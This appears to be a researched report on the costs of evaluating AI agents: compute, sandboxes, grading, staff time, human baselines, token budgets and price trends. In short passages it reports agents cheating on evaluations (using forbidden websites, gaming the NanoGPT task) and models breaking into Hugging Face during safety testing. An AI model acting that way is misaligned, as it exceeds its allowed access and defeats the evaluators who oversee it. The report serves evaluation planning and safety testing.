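| ResearchGym, GPT-5, three trials | Up to 180 A100-hours, $270–450* | Up to $150, paper's limit | None | $540–1,260 |

GPU rental prices vary, so these conversions are rough. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a study of models that judge video, uses a price of $4 an hour for an H200, the successor to the H100. At that rate, the GPU time for RE-Bench would cost 60% more.

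### METR's NanoGPT runs

In July 2026, METR reported on a more open-ended test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time on eight H100s. Since 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR ran six models once each to see how much further they could cut it.

Each agent had access to four H100 nodes, or 32 GPUs. METR spent more than $10,000 in all, and up to $10,000 on a single run lasting five days. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. On a $10,000 run with that split, free tokens would save $1,000 to $3,000 in model fees.

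METR says its setup was probably inefficient. The agents could use the GPUs at any time, so they ran a lot of experiments, many of them likely wasteful. Two of the contest's most prolific human contributors, who had set about 25 records between them, told METR they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. They had mostly worked on one GPU at a time. The best agent's final solution was about 1.5% faster than the record it started from, which METR equates to one or two human contributions.

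The 70% to 90% share therefore doesn't generalize well to other tests, because it depends on how many GPUs the evaluator provides and whether anything discourages the agent from using them.

### Sandboxes

Hardly anyone publishes sandbox costs. HAL's $40,000 excludes its Azure machines, and the costs in *Praxist* and *ScienceFlow* also cover only model fees. METR includes machine costs in its NanoGPT figures but doesn't list them separately from GPU costs.

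Sandboxes are probably a minor cost for ordinary coding tasks. As a rough estimate, if we assume that a small virtual machine costs 20 cents an hour and that each of HAL's 21,730 rollouts took half an hour, the machines would have cost about $2,200, or 5% of the model fees.

Sandboxes cost more when the task needs a large machine. MLE-bench uses a machine with an A10 GPU, 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of memory and four terabytes of fast storage. Running all 75 competitions at once would take about 300 terabytes of storage. EvalEval's $1.50 an hour is a price for the GPU, so the total is higher if the provider charges separately for the rest of the machine. Web agents also need a browser for each rollout, and companies that host browsers usually charge by the hour.

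Storage can continue to cost money after a run ends. ScienceFlow's agent saves a copy of its whole workspace, including trained models, each time it gets a result, so that it can return to that point later. Someone has to decide how long to keep those copies.

Machines also cost money while they wait for the model. If an agent takes 100 turns and the model needs 30 seconds to answer each time, the sandbox sits idle for 50 minutes. That idle time costs 17 cents on the 20-cent-an-hour machine and $16.67 on a node of eight H100s at $2.50 an hour each. One way to reduce this cost is to run the agent on a cheap machine and rent GPUs only while a training job is running.

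A time limit on the agent doesn't always limit how long the GPU is rented. Starace and colleagues stopped the clock whenever an agent was retrying a failed call to the model, which happened often because of rate limits and server errors, so a "12-hour" rollout could occupy its GPU for longer. Agents also waste machine time. In one ResearchGym rollout, the agent sent more than 55 messages to check on a training job without noticing that it had stalled.

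Security also adds expense, mostly in engineers' time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. A container that protects the evaluator's laptop from a coding agent's mistakes may not contain a model that is good at hacking.

### Grading

A script grades MLE-bench submissions by comparing the agent's predictions with the right answers. PaperBench is expensive to grade because a judge model checks each of the 8,316 criteria for its 20 papers in a separate call, which includes the paper and the relevant parts of the agent's code. This takes about 50 million input tokens per paper.

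Starace and colleagues compared several judges with human experts. The F1 score in the table measures how well a judge's pass-or-fail marks matched the experts'. A perfect match scores 1, and random marking scored 0.49.

| Judge | Cost per paper | Cost for 20 papers | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | $160 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | $1,320 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | $1,440 | 0.78 |
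| GPT-4o | $120 | $2,400 | 0.73 |
| o1 | $830 | $16,600 | 0.84 |
| Human expert | $1,200 | $24,000 | The standard for the others |

Grading with o1 would have cost twice as much as the rollouts, for a gain of 0.01 over o3-mini. The human figure is based on 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. It's probably too low, since Starace and colleagues also report that experts needed tens of hours per paper.

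They tried merging the most detailed criteria into broader ones. On one submission, this made grading ten times cheaper and only slightly worse. They call this preliminary, and in other cases the merged grading was unsatisfactory.

Newer judges show a similar spread in price. In *PlaylistEval*, 17 models each judged the same 630 items. One pass cost $82.21 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, $9.11 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and $1.69 in GPU time with a small open-weight Gemma model. An evaluator who runs the judge on rented GPUs still has to budget for it. *GISTBench* (2026), which tests how well models infer people's interests, puts the cost of evaluating one small Llama model at 54 H100-hours to produce the answers and 108 to judge them. (Neither is an agent benchmark, so their totals say little about what an agent's work would cost to judge.)

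Some results need repeated measurement rather than a judge. Training times in the NanoGPT speedrun vary from run to run, so an agent can mistake luck for progress. METR reran every solution that claimed an improvement at least 40 times. One training run uses eight GPUs for about 86 seconds, so 40 reruns take 7.6 GPU-hours, or about $19 at EvalEval's rate, excluding startup time. The reruns showed that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had not made the progress they had both appeared to make.

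### Staff time

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the team produces one:

1. Staff set up access to the model. For an unreleased model, they also set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behavior in the company's software interface. For an open-weight model, they look for a host that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because some of the tasks are secret.
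2. They try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
3. They launch six rollouts of each task in the main set, about 1,000 in all.
4. They restart rollouts when the infrastructure breaks, and repair tasks that turn out to be faulty.
5. They check whether the token budget was large enough, and search the transcripts for signs of cheating with language models, keywords and their own reading. Several people then review the suspicious rollouts and settle the scores.

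The 1,000 rollouts take about a day in theory, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR says limited capacity is one reason some models never get a time horizon. In May 2026, it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

METR doesn't put a price on this work, but in the NanoGPT study it valued a junior AI researcher's time at $150 an hour. At that rate, one person working full time for one to two weeks costs $6,000 to $12,000, and METR needs more than one person. Staff time can easily cost more than the $5,500 of GPU time and tokens in the 2024 MLE-bench run.

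Checking for cheating takes up a good part of the work, and cheating is common enough that evaluators can't skip it. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 PaperBench rollouts because the agents had used forbidden websites. In the *Praxist* run, the team's checks rejected 90,423 attempts, and on nine of the 75 tasks they discarded everything that had led to the best result. METR redesigned its NanoGPT task several times after agents tried to cheat on early versions. It also set aside a batch of runs from an older starting point because the models seemed to know what human contributors had done next.

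### Human baselines and test materials

MLE-bench gets its human baseline for free, because Kaggle publishes how thousands of human competitors did. Most other benchmarks have to pay for one.

To calculate its time horizons, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and times them on most of its tasks. For some tasks, it uses experts' estimates instead. METR averages the times from successful attempts only, so it needs extra attempts to make up for the failures.

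RE-Bench's human baseline consists of 71 expert attempts. If each lasted the full eight hours, they took 568 hours in total, which would cost $85,200 at $150 an hour. A full run of the benchmark with an agent costs around 2% of that. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. At the $100 an hour they assume for grading, a single 48-hour attempt would cost $4,800, 12 times the price of an o1 rollout.

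These are one-time costs, so a benchmark that tests 50 models can spread them over all 50. An organization that writes private tasks for one evaluation has to pay the whole amount itself.

Skipping the baseline is cheaper but leaves a large uncertainty. For the NanoGPT study, METR interviewed two contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind each past record. METR concluded that each 1% of extra speed takes about $2,500 of human labor, and calculated from this that Opus 4.8 is a better buy than a human for budgets up to $3,300. That limit would be $120 if the human cost were $1,000 per 1%, and $14,400 if it were $10,000.

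Writing the tasks and grading rules also takes skilled labor. Each PaperBench grading rubric took many tens of hours to write, with help from one of the original paper's authors. At an assumed 50 hours each and $100 an hour, the 20 rubrics would have cost $100,000, about ten times as much as a full run. For ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues used software and a language model to narrow 1,387 papers to 90, then selected five by hand.

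Buying test material can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which the model must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten such tasks would cost $500,000 to $1 million before any agent had run. A flaw also loses its value as a test once its details become public, so the evaluator would have to keep buying new ones.

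## How cost grows with the length of the task

Longer tasks make both people and agents more expensive to test. The cost of paying people is easy to predict, because eight hours of work costs eight times as much as one. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), METR's David Rein says that paying people to attempt METR's main task set cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Those tasks take people ten hours at most, and Rein expects the cost to become a real problem once tasks take weeks or months. The cost of running an agent is harder to predict, because nobody knows in advance how many tokens a longer task will need.

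### Tokens and human time

The broadest data come from *More compute, more capability*, a paper by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It covers 289 tasks that at least one agent solved, of which 211 are METR's software tasks and 78 are AISI's own short cybersecurity exercises. For each task, AISI took the fewest tokens that any agent needed to succeed and plotted that number against the time a skilled person would take. Using the minimum removes much of the waste, so the count is closer to the amount of work the task requires.

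AISI found that the two quantities follow a power law, which has the form

> tokens = *c* × (human time)^*b*

If the exponent *b* is 1, doubling a task's length doubles the tokens it needs. With a smaller *b* the tokens less than double, and with a larger *b* they more than double. AISI gives a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It also says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a minute-long task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on week-long work.

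The exponent and the round numbers are inconsistent if the exponent is *b*, the power of task length that token use scales with. Suppose a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens. With an exponent of 1.0, an hour-long task takes 300,000 tokens and a 40-hour task takes 12 million. With an exponent of 0.7, they take 88,000 and 1.2 million. *b* would have to be about 1.6 for the 40-hour task to take a billion.

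The most likely explanation is that AISI's exponent describes human time as a function of tokens. In that case, *b* is its reciprocal, between 1.0 and 1.4. At the upper end, if a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, a one-hour task takes 1.7 million and a one-week task takes about 340 million, which is much closer to AISI's round numbers.

AISI also found that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million per task lengthened the best models' estimated time horizon on the cybersecurity tasks from about two hours to 14. AISI defines the time horizon as the task length at which it expects an agent to succeed 80% of the time, which is stricter than the usual 50%. The horizon grew sevenfold as the budget grew 20-fold, so it rose as roughly the 0.65 power of the token budget. This measurement differs from the fewest tokens per success, so it supports the inverse reading but doesn't prove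 it.

Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks multiplies the tokens by 4 to 8 if the exponent is *b*, and by 8 to 20 if it is the inverse of *b*. Evaluators should budget for the second range, because even if AISI did fit tokens as a function of time, the true relationship is probably steeper than the fit. The data leave out every task that no agent finished within its budget, and those tend to be the long, expensive ones.

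Another reason tokens rise faster than the amount of work is that an agent rereads its history on every turn. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested 27 models on 191 tool-use tasks and found that, for every model, doubling the number of times the agent called it more than doubled the tokens used.

AISI has tested its power law only on software and cybersecurity tasks, and individual tasks lie well above or below the line. It is still good enough to show that a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *The Last Ones* is a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or about 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. Rein said in September 2025 that METR had been using a limit of about 8 million tokens per rollout, which at the same rate would cover a little over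 five hours of human work.

### From tokens to dollars

A single rollout is usually inexpensive, even with a budget of 50 million tokens. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published tests in which they gave agents much larger budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that rollouts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular instead limited its rollouts to 1,000 turns. These cost under $1 on the easier tasks, up to $20 on the medium ones and most of the hard ones, and close to $100 on a few.

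The total cost is large because a full evaluation takes many rollouts. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) describes a full evaluation with five rollouts of each of 107 tasks, at 50 million tokens per rollout. Those 535 rollouts would cost $5,350 per model at $10 each, or $32,100 at $60 each.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost per run for several models on *The Last Ones*. AISI ran each model ten times with a limit of 100 million tokens. The other two columns are calculated from the cost per run.

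| Model | One 100M-token run | Ten runs | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 | $850 | 85 cents |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $460 | 46 cents |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $12 | 1.2 cents |

The Opus runs cost 85 cents per million tokens, far less than Anthropic's list price for new input, so most of the tokens must have been input reread from the cache. The table uses the prices each model's developer advertises, but AISI ran the two open-weight models through other hosts and may have paid more or less for them than the table shows.

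The DeepSeek run costs a seventieth as much as the Opus run, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than even the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 got as far through the exercise as Opus 4.5. AISI's fairer comparison uses only shorter tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. On these, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, 45 times as much as V4-Pro at $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2 at $6.12.

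A model with lower token prices can also cost more per success. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, reports costs per success of $93.30, $18.90 and $11.20 for the models it compares. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of the group but was not the cheapest per success, because its rollouts were longer and it failed more often.

### MirrorCode

*The Last Ones* takes a person about 20 hours. METR and the research group Epoch AI have built *MirrorCode*, a coding benchmark with tasks that would take a person weeks or months. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and see some of the tests. It passes only if its version produces exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden ones.

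The public leaderboard uses 15 programs. Each agent rebuilds each program in two programming languages and attempts each of the resulting 30 tasks three times, for a total of 90 rollouts. Each rollout can use up to 10 billion tokens and run for up to seven days. Many coding benchmarks stop an agent once it has spent about $1 to $10 on a task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Epoch AI has published the cost of two rollouts. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI between two and 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, narrowly missing the benchmark's standard. The other rollout, on one of the largest programs, took 19 days and cost $2,600.

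The seven-day limit applies to the leaderboard. The earlier experiments in the MirrorCode paper, including the 19-day rollout, had no time limit, but they had a smaller budget of 1 billion tokens on all but the largest programs. At the same daily rate of spending, the leaderboard's time limit would have stopped the 19-day rollout after about $960.

Neither the benchmark's website nor the leaderboard, where Epoch AI describes its method in more detail, gives a total cost per model, but the two published rollout costs allow a guess. The total would be $22,600 if all 90 rollouts cost as much as gotree, and about $86,000 if they all cost $960. Tens of thousands of dollars per model is therefore plausible, though two rollouts are a small sample, and a model that gives up early would cost less. Machine time adds little, since 90 sandboxes running for a full week at 20 cents an hour would cost about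 $3,000.

MirrorCode also provides a rough check on AISI's claim that week-long work takes billions of tokens. If Opus 4.7's tokens cost about as much on average as the 85 cents per million in AISI's exercise, $251 bought roughly 300 million tokens, enough for at least two weeks of human work. AISI's estimate is therefore probably too high for tasks of this kind, which suit an agent well because the original program provides a precise specification and the agent can test its work as often as needed.

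### Choosing a token budget

Cost per success is the most useful guide for deciding when to stop a rollout, because it includes the cost of failed rollouts. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from cybersecurity tests. On one task, a rollout cost $3.81 on average and 1.7% of rollouts succeeded, so each success cost $224. On a harder one, a rollout cost $40.18 on average and about 4.2% succeeded, so each success cost $965.

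The successful rollouts themselves were much cheaper, at $2.87 and $7.15. An agent stops when it succeeds but usually continues to the limit when it fails. This suggests that the limit of 1,000 turns was too high for the harder task. If all the successes had come within the first $10 of spending, a $10 limit would have cut the cost per success from $965 to at most $240.

A limit can also be too low, because the evaluator then pays for every rollout and sees hardly any successes. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success at a range of limits on their difficult tasks. In both datasets, the cost per success fell at first as the limit increased, then rose once most of the remaining agents had made a fatal error or were working on something they couldn't solve.

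The table illustrates this with invented numbers. An evaluator runs 100 rollouts at $1 per million tokens, and those that succeed do so at different points.

| Limit, tokens | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each added success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | $100 | $100 | |
| 5 million | 10 | $478 | $48 | $42 |
| 10 million | 30 | $878 | $29 | $20 |
| 20 million | 40 | $1,528 | $38 | $65 |
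| 50 million | 45 | $3,253 | $72 | $345 |

The cost per success falls as long as each added success costs less than the average so far. Going from 5 million to 10 million tokens adds 20 successes at $20 each, which lowers the average from $48. Going from 10 million to 20 million adds 10 more at $65 each, which raises the average again, so the cost per success is lowest near 10 million tokens.

AISI suggests that setting the budget at this lowest point can get the most out of an evaluation without overspending. That works for estimating what the agent's work costs, but it can understate what the agent is capable of. In the invented example, a 10-million-token limit gives a success rate of 30%, although the model can reach 45%. AISI's own illustration has the same problem, with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The smaller budget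 uses at most 40 million tokens per success, compared with up to 167 million for the larger one, but it misses most of the model's ability. For a safety test, the evaluator has to keep raising the limit until new successes stop appearing. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, about 8% of tasks were solved only between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

How far successes continue as the token budget grows depends heavily on the benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks, with five rollouts per task in each of two versions of the test. The next table shows what the models gained from the extra tokens. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures. The cost is an upper limit because it assumes that every rollout uses its whole budget, with five rollouts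 per task at 85 cents per million tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase | Extra cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 | $5,950 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 | $990 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 | $460 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 | $2,100 |
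| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 | $4,240 |

An evaluator could spend almost $6,000 more per model on SWE-Bench Pro and learn nothing. On FrontierMath, spending less than $500 could raise the score by almost 12 points, but that result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

McFadyen and colleagues describe the 1.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench as limited, but they raised the budget by only about a third, so the small gain doesn't show that the curve is flat. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain is nearly as large as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the 10-million-token limit.

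When the success rate keeps rising with the token budget, each gain of the same size costs more than the last. AISI found that every doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens per rollout adds five points, the next five points take another 20 million, and the five after that take another 40 million.

After some point, starting a new attempt may be better than extending the old one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and compared each agent's progress with what it would gain from repeated independent attempts. The agents' rate of improvement rose to a peak and then declined, until extra tokens in one long session had no lasting advantage over fresh attempts. This point varied, but an evaluator with a fixed budget can use it to choose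 between a few long sessions and many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on tasks where the agent builds something in a sandbox, because each new attempt has to start from nothing.

An evaluator can draw a curve for a new benchmark from one set of rollouts with a high token limit, provided that the software records how many tokens each agent had used when it succeeded. A rollout that succeeded at 12 million tokens counts as a failure at a limit of 10 million and a success at a limit of 20 million.

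This shortcut is imperfect because, as METR (2026) points out, an agent that knows it has a week may plan differently from one that knows it has a day. The first 10 million tokens of a 50-million-token rollout may therefore differ from a rollout with a 10-million-token limit. METR tells its agents their limit. An evaluator who does the same should confirm the chosen limit with a few rollouts run under it before paying for the whole set.

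The pilot can be fairly cheap. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart by fitting a statistical model to only 20 rollouts, each cut off at 1 million tokens. Those rollouts use at most 20 million tokens, compared with nearly 27 billion for the full evaluation. But newer models solve tasks that earlier ones never did, and the researchers found it hard to predict which ones. A cheap pilot can therefore rank two models without revealing the new abilities that a safety tester most wants to find.

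### The dispute over cost per human hour

A month-long task is expensive whether an agent or a person does it. If agents' costs rise faster than people's, the longest time horizons describe work that nobody would pay an agent to do, and most evaluators will soon be unable to afford tests of that length. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that agents' costs were already rising faster than people's.

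Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as what it spends on a task as long as its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon that spends $20 on a two-hour task has an hourly cost of $10.

METR hadn't published the costs in that form, so Ord worked from a chart that METR released with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows the time horizon each model reaches at different spending limits per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line, and Ord could read off the hourly cost at any point on a model's curve. He focused on the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and the "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

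Hourly costs at the sweet spots ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs were far higher near the top of the curves, where Grok 4's rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, almost three times the human rate. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs both at the sweet spots and near the top of the curves. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

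The $350 is the weakest number in the argument, as Ord partly acknowledges. METR's chart estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from those of the older o1, and Ord thought the true figures might be several times lower. o1 cost 7.5 times as much per token as o3 did after OpenAI cut o3's price. If METR applied o1's prices, the $350 would fall to about $47 at o3's reduced price. The o3 and GPT-5 curves also contribute most to the trend's apparent steepness.

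Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that higher costs need to be interpreted carefully. An agent's bill can rise because it is doing larger tasks or because it is spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task, and only the second makes agents worse value. Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but it illustrates the point with invented data.

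A longer reply to Ord, linked in the comments on Redwood Research's post, used METR's real data. It argues that Ord divides the price of long tasks by a shorter horizon. METR calculates a horizon by fitting one curve to an agent's results on tasks of all lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a higher spending limit lets the agent finish a few more tasks of four hours or longer, the whole curve shifts and the horizon lengthens, perhaps to 1.6 hours. Ord then divides the spending limit by 1.6, even though the limit has to be high enough to pay for the four-hour tasks.

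Suppose an agent costs $4 per human hour, so a four-hour task costs $16. Dividing $16 by 1.6 hours gives $10 an hour, which is 2.5 times too high. The real error is larger because the limit has to cover the most expensive successes, not just typical ones. GPT-5's successful rollouts on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a limit of more than $10 to produce a horizon in that range. Across the models in the reply, the method overstated the median hourly cost of successful tasks by 9 to 64 times.

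The reply's own method is more direct. For each model, it takes the successful rollouts on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times the length of the model's horizon, and divides the estimated cost of each by what a person would have cost. The median ratio is roughly 3% for recent frontier models, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Horizons grew almost as fast when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of what a person would have cost, doubling about every three months in both cases.

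These costs are also estimates. METR's data mostly give only one token count per rollout, so the reply multiplied it by the average of the input and output prices, which assumes that agents read and write equal numbers of tokens. The estimates were close to the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks.

The larger problem is that the 3% covers only successes. Among tasks of the same length, agents tend to succeed on those that are cheap for them, so the figure describes an unusually cheap group. The reply acknowledges this and reports that adding the failures raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed it little for most other models. A median can also hide expensive failures. In Irregular's harder example, a typical success cost $7.15 while the average rollout cost $40.18, because of failures that ran to the limit.

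The reply has better evidence on whether agents are getting more expensive relative to people. It uses more and newer models, and the costs of individual tasks instead of points on a chart. Rein's estimate roughly agrees with it. He told Filan that METR's longer tasks were at least ten times cheaper with an agent than with a qualified person. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that all of Ord's models were state of the art when they came out, so his comparison leaves out how much cheaper the same ability becomes later.

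A company buying work can set a low spending limit, keep the cheap successes and give the rest to a person. An evaluator has to pay for every failure, and wants a limit high enough to be sure that it didn't cause the failures. Ord's numbers are poor estimates of the cost of a successful task, but they are closer to what an evaluator risks spending on each rollout. His figures for GPT-5 at a two-hour horizon imply a limit of $240 per task, and an agent that gets stuck can use up all of it even if successful runs cost much less.

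An evaluator can start a budget from the 3% figure if they add the cost of failed runs. At the 50% horizon, one run fails for each one that succeeds. In *Beyond Task Success*, failed runs typically took about twice as many model calls as successful ones. If a success costs 3% of the human price and a failure costs 6%, the total cost per success is 9%. The table applies these rates to an engineer at $120 an hour.

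| Human time | Human cost | One success, 3% | Cost per success, 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $120 | $3.60 | $10.80 |
| 8 hours | $960 | $29 | $86 |
| 40 hours | $4,800 | $144 | $432 |
| 160 hours | $19,200 | $576 | $1,728 |

The lower rows cover tasks longer than those in METR's data, but they are consistent with the few known costs of long rollouts. At 3% of the human price, the 20 hours of *The Last Ones* would cost $72, and AISI's Opus runs cost about $85. Gotree would cost $288 if it takes a human two weeks, the low end of the estimate, and Opus 4.7 did it for $251. If it takes a human 17 weeks, the high end, that $251 is only 0.3% of the human price.

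METR notes that spending on an agent should ideally include everything it uses, such as the cost of running experiments. The table therefore gives only part of the cost of tasks that need GPUs.

The evaluator's spending limit can affect the total cost more than any of these percentages. With ten 40-hour tasks, five rollouts per task and a 50% success rate, the 50 rollouts cost $10,800 if failures cost twice as much as successes. If every failure instead reaches a limit of $1,000 per rollout, the total is $28,600 for the same 25 successes.

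## How the price of a run changes from one model generation to the next

Each cost in the previous sections is for one model at one date, and new models now come out within months of each other. Newer models make it cheaper to reach a fixed score, but testing the newest model may cost more, because it may use more tokens and evaluators give it harder tasks. People often confuse these two costs.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines its results into an Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, a model less than eleven weeks older, at about 15% of the cost per task. But that month's top scorer, Claude Fable 5.2, was also the most expensive of the 73 models in its class, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

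### The cost of reaching a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They took scores and token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark records. For prices, they used archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website and picked the cheapest provider at each date. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

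> log(cost of the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in log cost for models with the same score, so a β₂ of −1.6 means the cost falls by a factor of five each year. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

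| Benchmark | Data points | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

Gundlach and colleagues put the fall in price at 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms and the rest to better hardware and stronger competition.

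Epoch AI's own estimate is higher. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given score fell by 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The estimate covers three years and five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, which cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop by their calculation. (They name the earlier model as o3 but give the release date of o3-mini.) This example is far from typical, since a price falling 13-fold a year would fall only 47-fold in 18 months.

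The two estimates probably differ partly because prices fall fastest for new abilities. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The average therefore depends on how many recently reached scores the sample contains.

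The estimated rate also depends on the choice of subjects. Roodman and Bye found a 16- to 19-fold fall a year in mathematics and a 7- to 10-fold fall in games. The 13-fold estimate doesn't clearly contradict Gundlach and colleagues' results, since it is within their interval for AIME and only a little above their interval for GPQA Diamond.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall across the whole market. Zhu built a price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, the price per token roughly halved each year (a fall of 0.73 log points). The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Leaving out the benchmarks that Zhu flagged as contaminated (models may have seen the answers in training) moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, so the result is sensitive to the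 choice of benchmarks.

None of these rates is well established for long agent tasks. SWE-bench Verified is the only agent benchmark in Gundlach and colleagues' data, and the interval for its yearly price change runs from a 32-fold fall to a 1.5-fold rise. They also had no past prices for cached tokens, which are a large part of that benchmark's cost, so they used current prices. Evaluators who count on falling prices for agent runs would be safer assuming a fall of fivefold a year or less.

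### The cost of testing the newest model

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated what it cost to run the best-scoring model at each date on the same three benchmarks. That cost rose about 3- to 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If the price of a given amount of computation falls tenfold but the next gain in score takes 100 times as much computation, the new record-setting run costs ten times as much as the previous one.

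The 3- to 18-fold range is a poor guide to future costs. Few models set records, so the frontier samples contain only seven data points for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks. The period also includes the arrival of reasoning models, which use many more tokens because they reason at length before answering, and that jump may not recur. Some of the amounts are also tiny. The median cost of running GPQA Diamond on the most cost-efficient models was 8 cents, and an 18-fold increase would bring that to $1.44.

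Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant when they included all models instead of only the record-setters, although some models cost thousands of dollars to evaluate.

When the model changes, the ratio of the new price per task to the old is the ratio of the prices per token multiplied by the ratio of the tokens used per task. For example, if the old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses one million tokens per task, and the new one costs $5 per million and uses four million, the price per task rises from $10 to $20.

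| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Tokens per task | 1 million | 4 million |
| Cost per task | $10 | $20 |
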